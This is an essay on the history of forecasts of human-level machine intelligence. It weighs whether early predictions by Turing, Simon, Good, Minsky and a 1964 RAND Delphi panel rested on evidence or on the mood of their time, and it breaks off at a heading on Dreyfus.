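# Past Forecasts of Machine Intelligence: What They Rested On and What They Are Worth as Evidence

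## What would show whether a forecast of machine intelligence rested on evidence or on the mood of its time?

A timeline forecast states when machines will be able to do what people can do, either by naming a year or by spreading probabilities over several years. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when this would happen. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A forecast's lead time is the number of years from when it is made to the date it names, which is 24 years for the 50% date here. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the dates that the field's pioneers named have mostly passed. Whether those pioneers had evidence or only shared the confidence of their time affects how much anyone should trust current forecasts.

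Forecasters do not all mean the same event. The usual target is human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do essentially every task at least as well as people. Grace and colleagues, who read the H as "high", set the bar where "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire behind Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) set a lower bar, a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the even-odds date was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for FAOL, even though occupations consist of tasks and respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. In the next round, from December 2024, the dates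 were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The researchers do not know why the gap is so wide. The claim that "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" gives only the HLMI date and omits the much later one for FAOL.

Confidence in such dates has risen and fallen. In the years after the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research got its name, some pioneers, including I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, expected machines of general intelligence within a few decades. By the early to mid 1970s most researchers had seen how hard the problem was, and few still gave dates. Historians disagree about when this retreat began. Muehlhauser (2016), who read several histories of AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, found one that starts the disappointment in 1966 and another that counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. In the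 1980s companies and governments put large sums into expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. When these disappointed, funding and interest fell in what is called an AI winter. In the quieter years that followed, dates came mainly from a small circle of futurists. The present surge is the largest since the 1960s. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates within about five years.

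### Three explanations of a confident date

A reversal occurs when a community markedly changes its forecast dates or stops giving them. The obvious explanation is specific evidence, such as a result, measurement or trend that the forecaster could cite and others could check. For example, if someone projects the price of computing forward to the day when a machine can match the brain, a critic can dispute the price, how fast it is falling, or the estimate of how much computing the brain does.

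A forecast date may also come from the assumptions, hopes and fears that researchers and their funders share at the time. Muehlhauser describes the 1950s and 1960s as arguably the peak of futurism, when governments funded institutes that made long-range forecasts and the best-known studies of how poorly experts predict were still decades away. A bold date was easier to believe then. Forecasters could have been sincere, because people rarely notice that they are assuming something when everyone around them assumes it too.

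Alternatively, incentives and selection bias may have distorted the forecasts that reached us. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that when money for AI was hard to get the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". On his account, exaggeration grew when funding was scarce, so bold claims are not a simple sign of good times. Selection bias arises when the people whose words survive differ from everyone else. The great majority of early AI publications contain no predicted date, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected it. Later collectors then gathered the forecasts that were easy to find, and people are more likely to quote a striking sentence than the qualification that followed it.

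Sociologists have studied the incentives involved in what they call the sociology of expectations, which examines how hopes for a technology arise and spread, mostly outside formal forecasting exercises. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposes studying what people accomplish now by making a prediction, leaving aside whether it will come true. On this view, a forecast is also a promise that draws attention and money, influences what colleagues work on, and makes a line of research respectable before there is any product to show.

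Brown and Michael's own case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, one British company expected to hold clinical trials in 1996. When Brown and Michael later interviewed surgeons, researchers and regulators, many of them thought the old hopes naive, and a biotechnology researcher partly blamed the pressure to hype that comes with raising money. The interviewees disagreed about what this meant for stem cells, which were then the new promise. Some expected the same disappointment. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would avoid it, because putting a pig's kidney into a human goes against basic biology and growing human cells does not.

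Brown and Michael also borrow the idea of the "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who produce a piece of knowledge are uncertain about it because they have watched experiments go wrong, and outsiders who oppose the work are uncertain too. People who use the knowledge without producing it are the most confident, and a scientist looking for investors moves into their position. The same person can be cautious in the lab and certain in front of a funder without feeling any contradiction. A predicted date for AI in a grant proposal therefore deserves a different reading from one in a technical paper, even when the same person wrote both. Recollections are also poor evidence of past forecasts, because people tend to redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened. When Muehlhauser went back to original publications, he often found that later accounts did not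 match them.

All this comes from a small set of interviews about medicine. They show that promises can work this way in a science that depends on investors, but only the AI record can show whether they did so in AI.

### From a result to a date

Evidence and climate look like rivals, but both can be at work in a single forecast. No result contains a date for human-level machines. To get from one to the other a forecaster needs a bridging assumption, and the simplest kind is easy to write down. Suppose that a machine's score on some test stands at *s* in year *t* and rises by *r* points a year, and that *H* is the score the forecaster equates with human level. Then

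date = *t* + (*H* − *s*) / *r*

We can measure *s* and the past value of *r*, but we have to assume that *r* will hold in future and that a machine which reaches *H* can do what people do in general, rather than just score well on this test. The mood of the time can influence such assumptions without anyone noticing. According to one account quoted by Muehlhauser, the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. A better chess program brings HLMI nearer only if that belief is right. In 1982 *Fortune* reported a name, the "first-step fallacy", for the general mistake of treating success with a simple system as the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine.

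Bridging assumptions can also change while views of particular results hardly do. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, respondents moved their dates for 32 specific tasks earlier by an average of one year, but moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier by 13 years. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, and the list may have left out whatever impressed people in 2023. Still, one plausible reading is that researchers changed their minds less about the next steps than about how close those steps would bring them to HLMI.

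### Four checks

Four questions help to separate the explanations, and a reader can put them to any forecast whose documents survive:

1. Did the forecaster cite a result?
2. Did the dates move when results arrived, or when moods changed?
3. Did informed contemporaries who had the same results disagree?
4. Did anyone forecast against the mood?

In an invented case, Ilse Brandt runs a laboratory whose program solves school geometry problems. Its exam score has risen from 20% to 60% in four years. She announces in a lecture that the program will get full marks in four more years and that machines will do any intellectual work within twenty.

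Brandt cites a result that supports half of what she says. At ten points a year, the missing 40 points take four years, and anybody can redo the sum. The exam scores don't yield her twenty years for general machines. When a listener asks about that figure, she replies that geometry is reasoning in its purest form and that the rest is detail. That is her bridging assumption, and most of the audience already holds it. One check is to suppose a different result and see whether the forecast changes. Had the score risen only to 40%, the same arithmetic would have put full marks twelve years away. If Brandt would still have said "twenty years" for general machines, that date doesn't rest on the geometry program.

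A year later the score is 70%, exactly on trend, and she keeps both dates. Then the government announces a large programme for thinking machines, and the newspapers cover it. In her next lecture she says that machines that can do anything are ten years away, though no new result has come in. The timing suggests that she was influenced by the mood of the time, or was making a promise to attract some of the new funding. Brandt could fairly answer that funding speeds research, but she should then give her audience an estimate of how much.

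Evidence and mood are usually hard to separate, because results also affect the mood. The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but also two widely signed public letters on the dangers of AI and the first government moves to regulate it, so either evidence or mood could explain the 13-year shift. Cases where results and mood diverge are more informative. Brown and Michael describe circular reasoning in the familiar story of early hype and later disappointment. People take high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, then explain those expectations by its youth. It would be equally circular to infer the mood of 1965 from that year's forecasts and then use it to explain them, so the mood has to be measured separately, for example by grants or newspaper coverage.

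Brandt's colleague Tomas Reuter has run the same program and noticed that it fails when the figures are redrawn by hand. Like Brandt, he expects full marks on the exam in about four years, but he thinks general machine intelligence is a century away. They agree on the exam and disagree on everything else, which shows where the results no longer settle the question. This doesn't show who is right, or that either of them followed a fashion, since both may have good reasons for their bridging assumptions.

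The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, includes forecasts of a narrow, checkable milestone, when a model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, and the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2028. On general intelligence, by contrast, Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Even agreement would prove little by itself, because colleagues can share a bridging assumption as easily as a result.

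Suppose that five years later the government has cancelled its programme and respected researchers no longer predict dates. A junior researcher, Nadia Okafor, still publishes a forecast that machine intelligence will arrive in twenty years, based on a trend in the cost of computing. She can expect ridicule and no grant, so neither the mood of the field nor a wish for money explains her forecast well, and readers have reason to examine the trend closely. She may, however, just enjoy being contrary. Failing to find a forecast like hers would be only weak evidence that everyone shared the mood, because people who disagree with the mood of their field often keep quiet.

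The four checks help show how much a forecast should change other people's estimates, not whether it is true. Brandt may have picked up her twenty-year figure from the mood of her time and still be right. A likelihood ratio measures how much her forecast should count as evidence. It is how much more probable her announcement is if such machines really are twenty years away than if they are not. If she would have made it in either case, the ratio is 1, and her lecture should leave a listener's estimate unchanged, apart from any change the exam scores justify.

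## What did the first AI researchers forecast, and on what grounds?

The oldest dated forecast that people still quote comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer storing 10⁹ binary digits, roughly 125 megabytes, would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks misstates this as a 70% chance that the machine fools the person, but Turing's forecast required only a 30% chance.

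Turing supported his estimate with a calculation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce slightly more than 10⁹ digits. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on a program of that size being enough and on the sixty people knowing what to write. In 1950 he had no program that did anything similar.

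The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, contains no date for human-level machines. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if a chosen group worked together for a summer. They assumed that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which implies nothing about how long the describing would take. McCarthy may have hoped for more than he wrote, though the evidence for this is a recollection from fifty years later. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought".

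### The programs they could point to

By the end of the 1950s forecasters had working programs to cite. The best known was the Logic Theorist of 1956, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, which found proofs in symbolic logic. A program could in theory find any proof by applying every rule to every known statement until the theorem turned up, but that takes far too long, so the Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the likeliest paths. One was to start from the theorem and look for an earlier step that could have led to it. According to Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), the program proved some of the theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one of them with a shorter proof than theirs.

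The same three men then wrote the General Problem Solver, which split a problem into smaller ones and looked for a way to solve each. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used it to imitate an investment officer choosing shares for a trust. Burck reports that in several tests Clarkson's program predicted the officer's choices, down to the number of shares, "with astonishing accuracy".

Arthur Samuel of IBM had meanwhile taught a computer to play checkers. His program looked ahead through its own moves and the opponent's possible replies, and judged the resulting positions. It learned both by storing past positions with their outcomes and by adjusting how it judged a position. By 1964 it consistently beat Samuel.

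### Simon's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had prepared the talk together, and it appeared in print under both names as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. According to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

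1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out of the competition.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

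Conversable Economist quotes the last prediction only as far as "qualitative statements", and nearly any theory in psychology would satisfy that version. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording, which is much harder to satisfy.

None of the four predictions is a forecast of HLMI. Simon came closest in a separate sentence, where he said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". Muehlhauser takes this to suggest a few decades, mainly because of the ten-year predictions around it. Simon did not apply the ten-year limit to that sentence.

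Simon was fairly open about his evidence. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, one that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that played rudimentary chess. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". To justify the ten-year timeframe, he cited only these developments and the speed of research. The Logic Theorist was then about a year old, and he gave no measure of that speed, so he had a starting point for the formula that turns a test score into a date, but no rate.

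In 1964, seven years after the chess prediction, Burck wrote that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Samuel said this was because chess is vastly more complex than checkers and nobody had yet given it enough time or thought. Simon still thought his forecast was justified, and Burck reported that "he sticks to it".

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous forecast comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book, and so mistakenly put its deadline at 1985 instead of 1980.

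The next sentence in Simon's essay is about comparative advantage, an economist's rule for dividing up work. Suppose that in an hour a machine can prepare 100 payslips or dig 2 metres of trench over rough ground, while a worker can prepare 10 payslips or dig 1 metre. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to dig a metre it could prepare 50 payslips, while the worker could prepare only 10 in the time he takes, so the firm gets more done if the worker digs. In the same way, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, or dealing with others face to face.

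This passage doesn't quite support Muehlhauser's conclusion that Simon may not have meant HLMI at all. As the trench example shows, people keep a comparative advantage somewhere even when machines are better at everything, so Simon could expect both such machines and continued human employment. He also distinguished the two claims himself, writing "technologically" before the first and "economically" before the second. His technical claim is about as sweeping as it sounds, but it covers only what machines could do, not what they would cost, whereas Grace and colleagues require machines to be both better and cheaper than workers.

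The context of Simon's worst forecast does show that he was not predicting the end of human work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's picture of how people and machines would share tasks in 1985 has held up remarkably well. Simon's 1965 book also contains a proof, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) rediscovered, that new technology will not lower the wages of all workers.

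### How I. J. Good's dates slipped

The British statistician I. J. Good gave dates several times over twelve years, so we can see how his forecast changed. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, or about 13 to 30 years. The guess applied only if success came within a century, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If, for example, he put the chance of success within the century at 60%, and 20 years was his even-odds figure for the case of success, then his overall chance of an artificial brain by the end of 1978 was 30%.

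| When Good wrote | What he expected | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | End of 1978 (1972 to 1988) | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that could design better machines | 1978 | 16 |
| 1963–64 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | By the end of the century | Up to about 37 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

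The third forecast is usually dated 1965, but Good (1966) noted that he finished the first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Such a machine would have to do more than a useful mechanical brain, but Good expected it to follow soon after. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was nearly able to improve its own design, and that an "explosion" of ever better machines would then come.

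In 1962 Good forecast the same date as he had in 1958, as a forecaster would if he thought work was on schedule. By 1970, eight years later, he had postponed the date by 16 years.

His reasons in the 1958 lecture were general. Within ten years, electronic parts might work a million times as fast as nerve cells. Engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful. Simulating intelligence on ordinary computers had also met with "some limited success". He acknowledged the huge number of neurons in the human cortex as a consideration on the other side. In 1962 he added an argument by stages, in which the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would follow at many times the expense, and one like the baby Newton for a small percentage more. He put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1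 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The whole estimate depends on the lizard-level machine, which nobody had built.

### Minsky, and a quotation in *Life*

Minsky's early forecasts were loosely worded. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In a panel discussion that year, he said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, was solving problems about ten times as difficult as two years earlier. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that the 704 needed only a larger memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Minsky evidently believed that the main thing missing was the right program, which could be found at any time.

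In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to early programs that played games, learned to play them, did abstract mathematics and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s.

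A much bolder forecast is also attributed to Minsky. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature for *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years" (between 1973 and 1978). The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly estimated 15 years.

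Two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal. Problems elsewhere in Darrach's article give reason to take Minsky's denial seriously. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could work on the moon for months without direction from the earth, but according to Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also described following the robot through the Stanford Research Institute while it hunted for a block. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the project, told McCorduck that his team was changing computers during the visit and never showed Darrach a demonstration.

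However, a reporter who gets names wrong can still quote someone correctly, and Minsky had good reason to disown this quotation. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing that range is from 1981, and the earliest he could find of McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977. Minsky may have mistakenly recalled holding in 1970 a view he only came to later.

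Burck's article is a better check because it predates the dispute. In 1964 Minsky forecast that computers would be smarter than people "in many ways" in thirty years, or about 1994. To reach Darrach's dates, he would have had to move that forecast at least 16 years earlier within six years. Burck also reports Minsky saying that a computer might hold a reasonable conversation perhaps in ten years, or in five with hard work, but that "if we loaf, we may never have it". A reporter who dropped the conditions from a remark like that could end up with something close to the sentence in *Life*. Darrach's own article also gives reason to doubt that sentence. It describes Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert starting a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which would be an odd project if Minsky expected a computer to be reading Shakespeare a year after it ended.

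Minsky probably did not hold the view that Darrach attributed to him, but nobody can now show what he said. The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers expected in 1970, though it gives a decent idea of what a mass magazine would print.

### The assumptions that carried the dates

Early AI researchers relied on three assumptions to get from their programs to their forecast dates. The first was that chess holds the core of human intellect. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, trace this to the idea that a few great principles lie behind all intelligent behaviour, and that researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued more cautiously that the "program" a person uses for mathematical problems resembles the one they use to choose a chess move. They said that they had some evidence for this, and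 that without such similarities there could be no general theory of problem solving to discover.

Samuel had as much experience of game-playing machines as anyone, and he drew the opposite conclusion. He said his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" in seconds. He expected the same to be true of a championship chess program, if anybody ever built one. This proved true of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else that a person does.

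The forecasters also assumed that scientists would soon understand human thought. Simon told his audience in 1957 that research was "dissolving the mystery of how humans solve ill-structured problems", meaning problems with vague goals or no known method, such as most of those that executives face. Clarkson's imitation of the investment officer seemed to confirm this, but that officer's job was one that Clarkson could break down into steps. The difficulty was that designers had to put into conscious terms things that people do unconsciously. Good saw this in 1958, when he pointed out that a person can recognise a man's face without being able to draw it.

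Researchers predicted early dates mainly because they assumed that methods that worked on small problems would also work on large ones. This assumption failed because of what researchers call the combinatorial explosion. Suppose that a program looking for a proof can apply any of 10 rules at each step. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences of three steps, and in general *b* choices at each of *d* steps give *b* to the power *d* sequences. The table shows how long a computer would need to try them all at a million sequences a second, and how much time a good heuristic would save by cutting the choices at each step from 10 to 3.

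| Steps | 10 choices at each step | 3 choices at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a thousandth of a second | almost no time |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |
| 40 | 3 × 10²⁶ years | 385,000 years |

At 20 steps the heuristic cuts the search from millions of years to an hour. Someone who had only tried problems of that size could easily believe that the main difficulty was over, but at 40 steps the same heuristic is useless. A computer a thousand times as fast hardly helps, because it gets only three steps further in the first column and about six in the second. Real tasks also tend to offer more choices at each step than a logic exercise does, so the search takes even longer in both columns.

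The early researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion. Burck's article gives the number of possible choices in a game of checkers as 10⁴⁰, and Newell and Simon had turned to heuristics because trying every possibility was hopeless. But they lacked evidence that heuristics would still work as problems grew. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) says that after the first programs, Newell became increasingly occupied with the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from growing into a general theory of mind.

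### Which predictions came true

Chess is the clearest case. Simon's deadline was 1967 and Deep Blue won in 1997, so a prediction for ten years ahead took forty.

Whether a machine has since fulfilled the theorem forecast depends on what counts as discovering a theorem. In 1996 an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The machine found the proof, but people had posed the question, and Simon's forecast was that a machine would "discover and prove" a theorem. He left the judgment of computer music to unnamed critics. The computer at Illinois had already composed a suite by the time he spoke, and a judge whom he considered competent had found its music "aesthetically interesting". In 1964 Burck called the suite "no great shakes" and said that hearing it repeatedly tended to exasperate people. Computer models did not make up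 most of psychology by 1967, though they did become an established form of theory in the field. Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) was highly influential, according to *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*.

The forecasts of general intelligence did worse. Simon's twenty years ended in 1980, Good's last range ended in 2004, and Minsky died in 2016. Turing's forecast was more accurate than any of these. By 2000, desktop computers had about the memory he specified. No program then played his game as well as he had expected, but language models reached his standard in the 2020s, about 25 years late. His test was a five-minute conversation, which is much narrower than doing all human work.

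### What the evidence supplied and what the climate supplied

The results were real, and others could check them. Anyone could read the Logic Theorist's proofs, and Samuel could lose to his own program. The results justified the belief that computers could do some things that people had thought required intelligence, and they gave some support to forecasts of the next steps in games and logic. But nobody had measured progress for long enough to estimate its rate, or tested whether the methods worked on large problems. The results therefore gave no basis for predicting that something would take ten years, twenty years or "a generation".

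The forecasts rested partly on the confidence of the time. Simon told his listeners that he did not aim to shock them, if that were even possible "in an age of nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel". The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, six weeks before. Physicists had gone from splitting the uranium atom to building a bomb in under seven years, so ten years for a computer chess champion may not have sounded rash. The public debate about automation in the 1960s was similarly confident. *Automation Anxiety* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2013) describes its participants as sure they could manage the future and as seeing automation mainly as a problem of abundance.

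The figures also suggest a shared habit of thought, since forecasts made on such different grounds would not normally give the same number. Good reasoned from neurons and electronic parts, and Simon from problem-solving programs, but both arrived at twenty years. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that a study group on the needs of the US Air Force expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which was also twenty years away. Licklider was planning for computers that worked alongside people in the meantime. He expected this partnership to last 15 years, but allowed that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

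Money also had some influence, at least on which ideas people heard about. Good's 1958 lecture dealt largely with the perceptron, a machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned to tell patterns apart. Good reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and had not yet properly published his experiments. He said Rosenblatt's main contributions included a good name and a lot of publicity, which had helped bring in a $100,000 grant. Good still thought the work worth supporting, and he gave his own twenty-year guess to help decide how much to spend on artificial brains.

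The forecasters also responded differently as results came in. Good pushed his date later as the 1960s went on without a useful artificial brain. Simon kept his forecast in 1964, when only three years remained and chess programs still played like novices. He may have expected a breakthrough from his own laboratory, which he knew better than any outsider did. But if he had based his ten-year forecast on the speed of research, as he said in 1957, seven years of slow progress in chess should have led him to revise it.

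## How widely was their confidence shared at the time?

Simon, Good and Minsky were only a few of the people working on intelligent machines, and most of the others never published a date. If researchers who knew the same programs expected something very different, the programs were not conclusive evidence for the early forecasts, and those forecasts were the opinion of one group within the field.

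### A public argument in 1961

In 1961 McCarthy and Minsky publicly tried to win over a sceptic, John Pierce, who was then in charge of research at Bell Labs. Pierce had admitted that he was no expert on computers, then lectured on the limits of the AI programs of the day. Muehlhauser reprints much of the discussion that followed. McCarthy accepted what Pierce had said about current uses of computers, but called his general picture "almost completely false". He thought Pierce was judging future machines by the machines of 1961, and in some cases by practices that were already out of date.

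Minsky argued from the progress of the IBM 704 over the previous two years and offered some bets. He thought the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. Pierce called these "nice bets", but asked how long everyone would have to wait and whether he would live to see them settled. This was the gap in Minsky's argument, since he had bet on what a machine could do without setting a deadline. Pierce didn't offer a date either. He said he did not know what would happen, and that people enjoy talking about the future because nobody can prove them wrong in advance.

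Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel. He had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky, and he had no objection in principle to thinking machines. His friend Edward Moore, a mathematician, had once drawn a chart of computer scientists, ranging from those who saw computers as "glorified slide rules" to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore placed Shannon slightly towards the believers' end, and Shannon put Pierce near the middle. Everyone involved therefore knew that the optimists' colleagues held a wide range of views.

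Shannon's doubts were about design. Turing had proved that a computer can imitate any other machine, so a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain. But the imitation might be very slow, and it would first require an exact description of the brain, which nobody could give. Shannon also thought that computers and brains worked quite differently. One wrong connection usually made a computer fail, whereas the brain kept working when many parts broke down, and its wiring looked random in places. A computer did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's neurons were active at once.

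From this Shannon concluded that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components did a job together and no single component had a simple task. He was almost certain that engineers would have small enough parts within a decade. Good had been encouraged by the speed of electronic parts, but Shannon thought that even with the parts available, a solution to the design problem might be "very difficult for humans to invent". The neural networks behind today's language models fit his description fairly well, although they run on digital computers.

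In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing very spectacular from simulated neurons in that time unless scientists learned much more about real ones. He thought the problem of machines cleverer than people lay "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that Shannon did not find HLMI plausible within the next few decades, which seems right, though Shannon never gave a number. Yet in the same article Shannon warned that predictions about technology usually prove too cautious, because people project in a straight line while science grows exponentially.

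In his 1960 paper, Licklider also planned around not knowing when machines would be able to think alone. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He allowed five years to develop such a system and said the period of using it, before machines could think alone, might last "10 or 500" years, so the plan made sense on almost any timeline. From 1962 he ran the Pentagon office that paid for much of the early AI research, so at least one important funder had reasons to support the work even if human-level machines were far off.

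Besides these two doubters and one agnostic, Muehlhauser found no AI scientists who had written pessimistic forecasts before about 1968, although he did not search exhaustively. The three still matter in judging what the forecasts are worth as evidence. Shannon, for example, knew the programs as well as almost anybody, and he came to a different view of what they implied.

### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

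RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, put similar questions to a larger group. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, which replaces a discussion around a table with a series of questionnaires. It works as follows:

1. Each expert answers alone, for example by giving the year in which an event will have become as likely as not to have happened.
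2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers and ask those who differ from the majority for their reasons.
3. They pass the reasons on to the whole panel, and everyone may revise.
4. They repeat this until the answers settle or the rounds run out.

The method is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, or from defending a view only because they have already stated it in public. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They set up six panels on subjects such as automation, space and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart, typically with 14 or 15 replies per round.

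The automation panel considered when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with a question that was easier to check, which was when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, then 26 years away, and the middle half narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

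A machine could pass that test and still be unable to do most human work, so the median date of 1990 was not a forecast of HLMI. The panel agreed more closely on the IQ machine than on most of the study's other forecasts. Across all the forecasts, the middle half of the answers spanned, on average, about as many years as there were between 1964 and the median date. For the IQ machine, the middle half spanned 16 years, and the median date was 26 years away. The method may have produced some of this agreement, since Gordon and Helmer conceded that hearing the group's opinion puts mild pressure on people to conform.

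The panel gave similar dates for other technologies in the study, which suggests that its confidence came less from AI programs than from a general faith in technology.

| Event | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 |
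| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 |

None of the four arrived by its median date, or by 2000. Machines that could read and answer a whole IQ test of this kind did not come until the 2020s, about thirty years late. The study's best-known error in the other direction also came from optimism. The population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but Bauman points out in the RAND retrospective *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the world had nearly reached that figure by 2020. Gordon and Helmer wondered at the time whether the panel was too optimistic, since its forecast depended on how widely people would accept birth control.

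The study is weak evidence of what AI researchers believed, because 42 of the 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that many had answered outside their own speciality. It does show that a group of technical planners well outside Simon and Minsky's circle expected impressive machines within a generation, but they disagreed about whether machines would ever become the leading intelligence on earth.

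### Dreyfus's attack

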